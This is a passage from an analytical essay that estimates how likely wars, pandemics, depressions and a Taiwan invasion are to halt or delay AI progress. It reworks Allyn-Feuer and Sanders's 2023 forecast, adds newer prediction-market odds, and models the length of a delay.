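The chips would probably keep running too. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts uses about 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff and repairs might cost as much again. If the chip normally rents for $2 an hour, the price could fall by 84%, to about 32 cents, before its owner would save money by switching it off. Lenders who seized chips from a bankrupt developer would have a strong reason to rent them out, perhaps to a rival. Low prices could help university researchers and small companies if they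 still had money to spend.

It is less clear whether a research team would stay together. The German memory-chip maker Qimonda went bankrupt in January 2009, at the worst point of a global credit crisis, and found no buyer for the whole business. Its plants stopped making memory, and Texas Instruments bought several hundred of its machines for $172.5 million to make a different kind of chip. Elpida, a Japanese memory-chip maker, went bankrupt in 2012, when credit was easier to get. Micron bought it the next year and still makes advanced memory at Elpida's former plant in Hiroshima. An AI developer that failed in a general credit collapse could end up like Qimonda, with its machines in use elsewhere and its staff scattered.

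## Estimating the chance and length of a halt

The most detailed published attempt to estimate the odds of these shocks is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which is more than three years old. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked what could delay "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, for factors such as algorithms, robots, chip production and regulation, and got a 0.4% chance of achieving it by 2043.

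The 0.4% forecast is now mainly of historical interest. It was based partly on doubts that early AI systems would do much to speed up AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that those doubts were too pessimistic. Its odds for war, pandemics and depressions are still useful because they don't depend on the rest of the forecast being right.

### How they reached 40%

A shock counts as a derailment here if it delays the milestone past the deadline, the start of 2043. A war that set AI research back six months would usually not count.

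Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their estimate for war with other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. That becomes 36% over 15 years if the yearly risk is constant. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then settled on 40% for any severe war because they expected advanced AI to give countries more reason to fight. They describe this as a substantial increase, but 30% and 10% combine to 37% if the two risks are independent.

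They then assumed that one severe war in four would be too limited, or come too late, to push the milestone past 2043. That gives a 30% chance (0.40 × 0.75) of derailment by war.

For natural pandemics, they used a study that implied a yearly risk of about 1% for something as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over 20 years. They cut the 18% to 5% because vaccines might come quickly or the delay might be short. For engineered pandemics, they converted three forecasts of extreme catastrophes into 20-year risks of roughly 2%, 2% and 6%, and chose 5%. The 6% is the shakiest, because they got it by multiplying the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for human extinction by ten, guessing that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely. Together, these estimates imply about a 10% chance that a pandemic derails AGI.

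They counted one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which suggests a 10% chance in 20 years. They then assumed that half of such depressions would cause a derailment, which gives 5%. That figure could be far too high or too low, because one event in 200 years is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from about 0.03% to 2.4%.

The chance of avoiding all three kinds of derailment is

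0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60

which leaves a 40% chance that at least one of them happens.

### The same odds over three years

Many AI developers now expect major milestones much sooner than 2043. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of a derailment over three of the forecast's 19.5 years is

1 − 0.60^(3/19.5) = 0.076

or about 8%. The same calculation works for each shock separately:

| Shock | Derailment before 2043 (%) | Over three years (%) | Derailment before 2100 (%) |
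|---|---|---|---|
| War | 30 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Pandemics | 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Depression | 5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| At least one | 40 | 7.6 | 16 |

The last column shows Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own forecast for a later deadline, 2100. Its figures are lower, even though more shocks would happen by then, because a war could delay AI research by decades and researchers could still reach the milestone in time.

That also shows why the three-year figure is weak. A shorter delay is enough to miss a nearer deadline, so some shocks that would not have counted in the original forecast now should. Their estimates of how likely the shocks are would give a three-year risk of about 12% if every severe war, depression and pandemic on the scale of 1918 caused a miss. This is too high in one respect, since a war in the last few months might come too late to slow anything, but it leaves out smaller shocks that could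 cause a delay of a few months.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially reduce their odds of a halt. That is sensible if the deadline stays at 2043, because fewer shocks would have time to happen before AGI was due, and there would be years left to make up a delay. The advice doesn't help much in judging whether a milestone due in 2029 will be late.

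### Objections and replies

Critics objected that the shocks are linked, so multiplying their probabilities is misleading. One pointed to the chain from the First World War through the Great Depression to the Second World War. Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and that he and his co-author had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not happen. Multiplying is correct if they succeeded. But the claim of independence is doubtful, because the 1918 influenza spread during a world war and soldiers brought plague to northern Italy in 1629. If pandemics and depressions only ever derailed AGI alongside a war, the chance of at least one derailment would fall from 40% to 30%, but the typical halt would be worse.

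In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate a 0.9% chance that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years leads to nuclear war with the United States. They multiply a 37% chance of invasion by a 50% chance that the United States fights and a 5% chance that the fighting turns nuclear. They also expect a breakdown in cooperation between the United States and China to add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of an AI or biological catastrophe by 2100, although they admit they made up the inputs for that calculation.

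Another objection is that most of the forecast's war risk comes from Taiwan, which would probably matter much less after the massive expansion of chip production that an earlier step assumes. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the forecast's odds might reflect today's distribution of factories too closely. The objection is much weaker for the next three years, because most of TSMC's advanced capacity will still be in Taiwan.

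Progress in AI could also change the risks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a government might attack a rival that was about to automate its economy, and that better biotechnology would make engineered pandemics easier. A critic replied that a world close to AGI should be less prone to depressions, and guessed that one financial crisis in ten would derail AI, rather than one in two. That would cut the depression risk from 5% to 1%. AI companies have borrowed heavily since then, so the critic's guess looks too optimistic.

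The forecast also treats extreme events as if they could only slow AI down. One critic gave 5% each to three events that might speed it up: an international race, a breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Adding them raised the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable. They would not make a derailing war less likely, but they matter for forecasting when a milestone will arrive. American research spending in the Second World War is a good reason to take them seriously.

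### Newer forecasts

Forecasts of a Taiwan invasion have multiplied since 2023, but their quality varies. McGuire and Ottinger use a 37% chance, which comes from about 800 forecasters, while McGuire himself puts it at 25%. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Two little-known websites, Project Muninn (*Recent PLA Military Activity*, 2026) and The Sharp Take, report spring 2026 prices from Polymarket, where people bet real money.

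| Forecasters | Invasion by | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 forecasters | Within ten years | 37 |
| McGuire | Within ten years | 25 |
| Manifold | End of 2027 | 22 |
| Manifold | End of 2029 | 37 |
| Polymarket (Project Muninn) | End of 2026 | 9 |
| Polymarket (The Sharp Take) | End of 2026 | 8 |
| Polymarket (The Sharp Take) | End of 2027 | 12 |

The Manifold prices look too high. The writer who cites them thinks so too, at least for 2027, and has bet accordingly. The other forecasts are closer to each other than they appear. The Sharp Take's two prices imply about a 4% chance of an invasion in 2027 if none happens in 2026, and a 37% chance over ten years is equivalent to 4.5% a year. Either rate gives 12–13% over three years.

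That figure could be too high or too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that market prices near zero are easy to distort, because someone else has to bet $19 to offset a foolish $1 bet at 5%. But an invasion forecast may leave out a blockade, which could also stop chip exports. A constant yearly risk also ignores Taiwan's election in January 2028. The danger could rise after that, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected, according to The Straits Times.

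If three-quarters of invasions caused a derailment, a 12% chance of invasion would mean a 9% chance of derailment by war. Adding the old three-year figures for pandemics and depressions would bring the total to about 11%, up from 8%. The difference is small given how rough the inputs are.

The Iran war of 2026 partly tests the assumption that most severe wars would cause long delays. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered the effects of the Strait of Hormuz staying closed for many more months. The closure had cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by around 70%. But electricity cost the chipmaker TSMC less than 3% of its revenue in 2024, so electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its plants. Epoch AI was more worried about losing the tens of billions of dollars a year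 that Gulf states invested in AI, and concluded that the war would not greatly affect the industry unless it escalated dramatically.

This shows that a war can involve the United States, damage data centres and close a major shipping route without causing a derailment. A forecast that counted every such war would need a much lower figure than 75%. This doesn't refute the 75% figure itself, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant it for an invasion of Taiwan or a war between great powers.

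There is less evidence for pandemics. McGuire and Ottinger still rely on a forecasting tournament published in 2023, in which experts gave a 1.8% chance, and superforecasters 3.8%, of a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. At a constant rate, that is 0.07% to 0.15% over three years. Both figures are far below the 1.6% in the earlier table, mainly because a pandemic could delay AI research while killing far fewer people.

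Forecasters usually give odds on recessions rather than depressions, so history is still the main guide. The economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa found in 2008 that, since 1870, a country had about a 3.5% chance each year of entering a slump in which output or consumption fell by at least 10%. That is seven times the 0.5% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. But many of those slumps came from the world wars, and most hit only some countries, so 3.5% would be the wrong rate for the forecast. Still, the finding suggests that 0.5% may be too low if a serious slump confined to the United States could slow AI.

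### From chance to length

A derailment is all or nothing, which hides the difference between missing a deadline by a month and missing it by 20 years. Suppose instead that progress runs at a fraction *f* of its normal pace for *T* years and then returns to normal. Researchers make *fT* years' worth of normal progress in that time, so they end up behind by

delay = *T* − *fT* = (1 − *f*)*T*

Half pace for four years therefore costs two years, the same as a complete stop for two years. The values in the next table are illustrations, not forecasts:

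| Shock | Pace, *f* | Duration, *T* (years) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 0.70 | 1 | About 4 months |
| Credit collapse that slows growth in compute | 0.73 | 3.5 | About 11 months |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips, fast recovery | 0.50 | 1.7 | 10 months |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips, slower recovery | 0.50 | 4 | 2 years |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips, very slow recovery | 0.50 | 15 | 7.5 years |
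| General nuclear war | 0 | 30 | 30 years |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both the fastest and the slowest estimates of recovery for Taiwan. In the fastest, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In the slowest, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first seems too optimistic, given how long it takes to build a single new plant, and the second too pessimistic, given the advanced plants outside Taiwan. About four years is more plausible, though nobody has good evidence for an exact figure.

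The formula leaves out any change of pace after the shock. American patenting rebounded in 1919, and a similar rebound in AI research would make up some of the lost time. Research could also slow further during a long shock, since chips wear out and improvements become harder to find, so the assumption of half pace for 15 years may be too optimistic.

A slowdown delays a milestone less when the milestone is already close. If it is *m* years away at the normal pace, researchers working at a fraction *f* of that pace reach it in *m*/*f* years. At half pace, a milestone one year away takes two years, so the delay is one year even if the shock lasts 15 years. A Taiwan war in 2027 could therefore delay a milestone due in 2035 much more than one due in 2028.

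Multiplying the chance of a halt by its length gives the average delay, so a 12% chance of losing two years is an average delay of about three months. Nobody would experience that average, because the most likely outcome is no delay from war at all, and the next most likely is a delay of a year or more. A company choosing where to build its next data centre should care more about the risk of that long delay than about the average.

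### When a delay becomes termination

Research that continues at a steady half pace still reaches every milestone eventually, as does research that stops completely and later resumes. A shock ends an innovative era for good only if the pace stays at zero or keeps falling towards it.

Suppose that after a shock, each year's pace is only 80% of the year before, because equipment fails and experts retire without training successors. The total progress from then on, measured in normal years, is

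0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4

If the pace of research declined gradually and never recovered, researchers would be late to reach a milestone now three years away and would never reach one five years away. A sudden drop to 10% of the earlier pace, followed by a recovery, would look far worse at first but do less harm in the end. Egypt's canals declined gradually after the Black Death.

Whether AI research followed that pattern would depend on whether people could replace chips and train engineers faster than they lost them, and whether they still wanted to. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly argue that by 2100, a shock would matter only if it left people permanently unable to build AGI or no longer interested in it.

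Their 16% for 2100 seems too high for that. In the 2023 tournament, forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4–8%. Adding the pandemic forecasts gives roughly 8–10% for either kind of catastrophe. Many such catastrophes would still leave enough people and industry to start again, as the Black Death did in western Europe. The chance that one of these shocks permanently ends AI research this century is probably no more than a few per cent.
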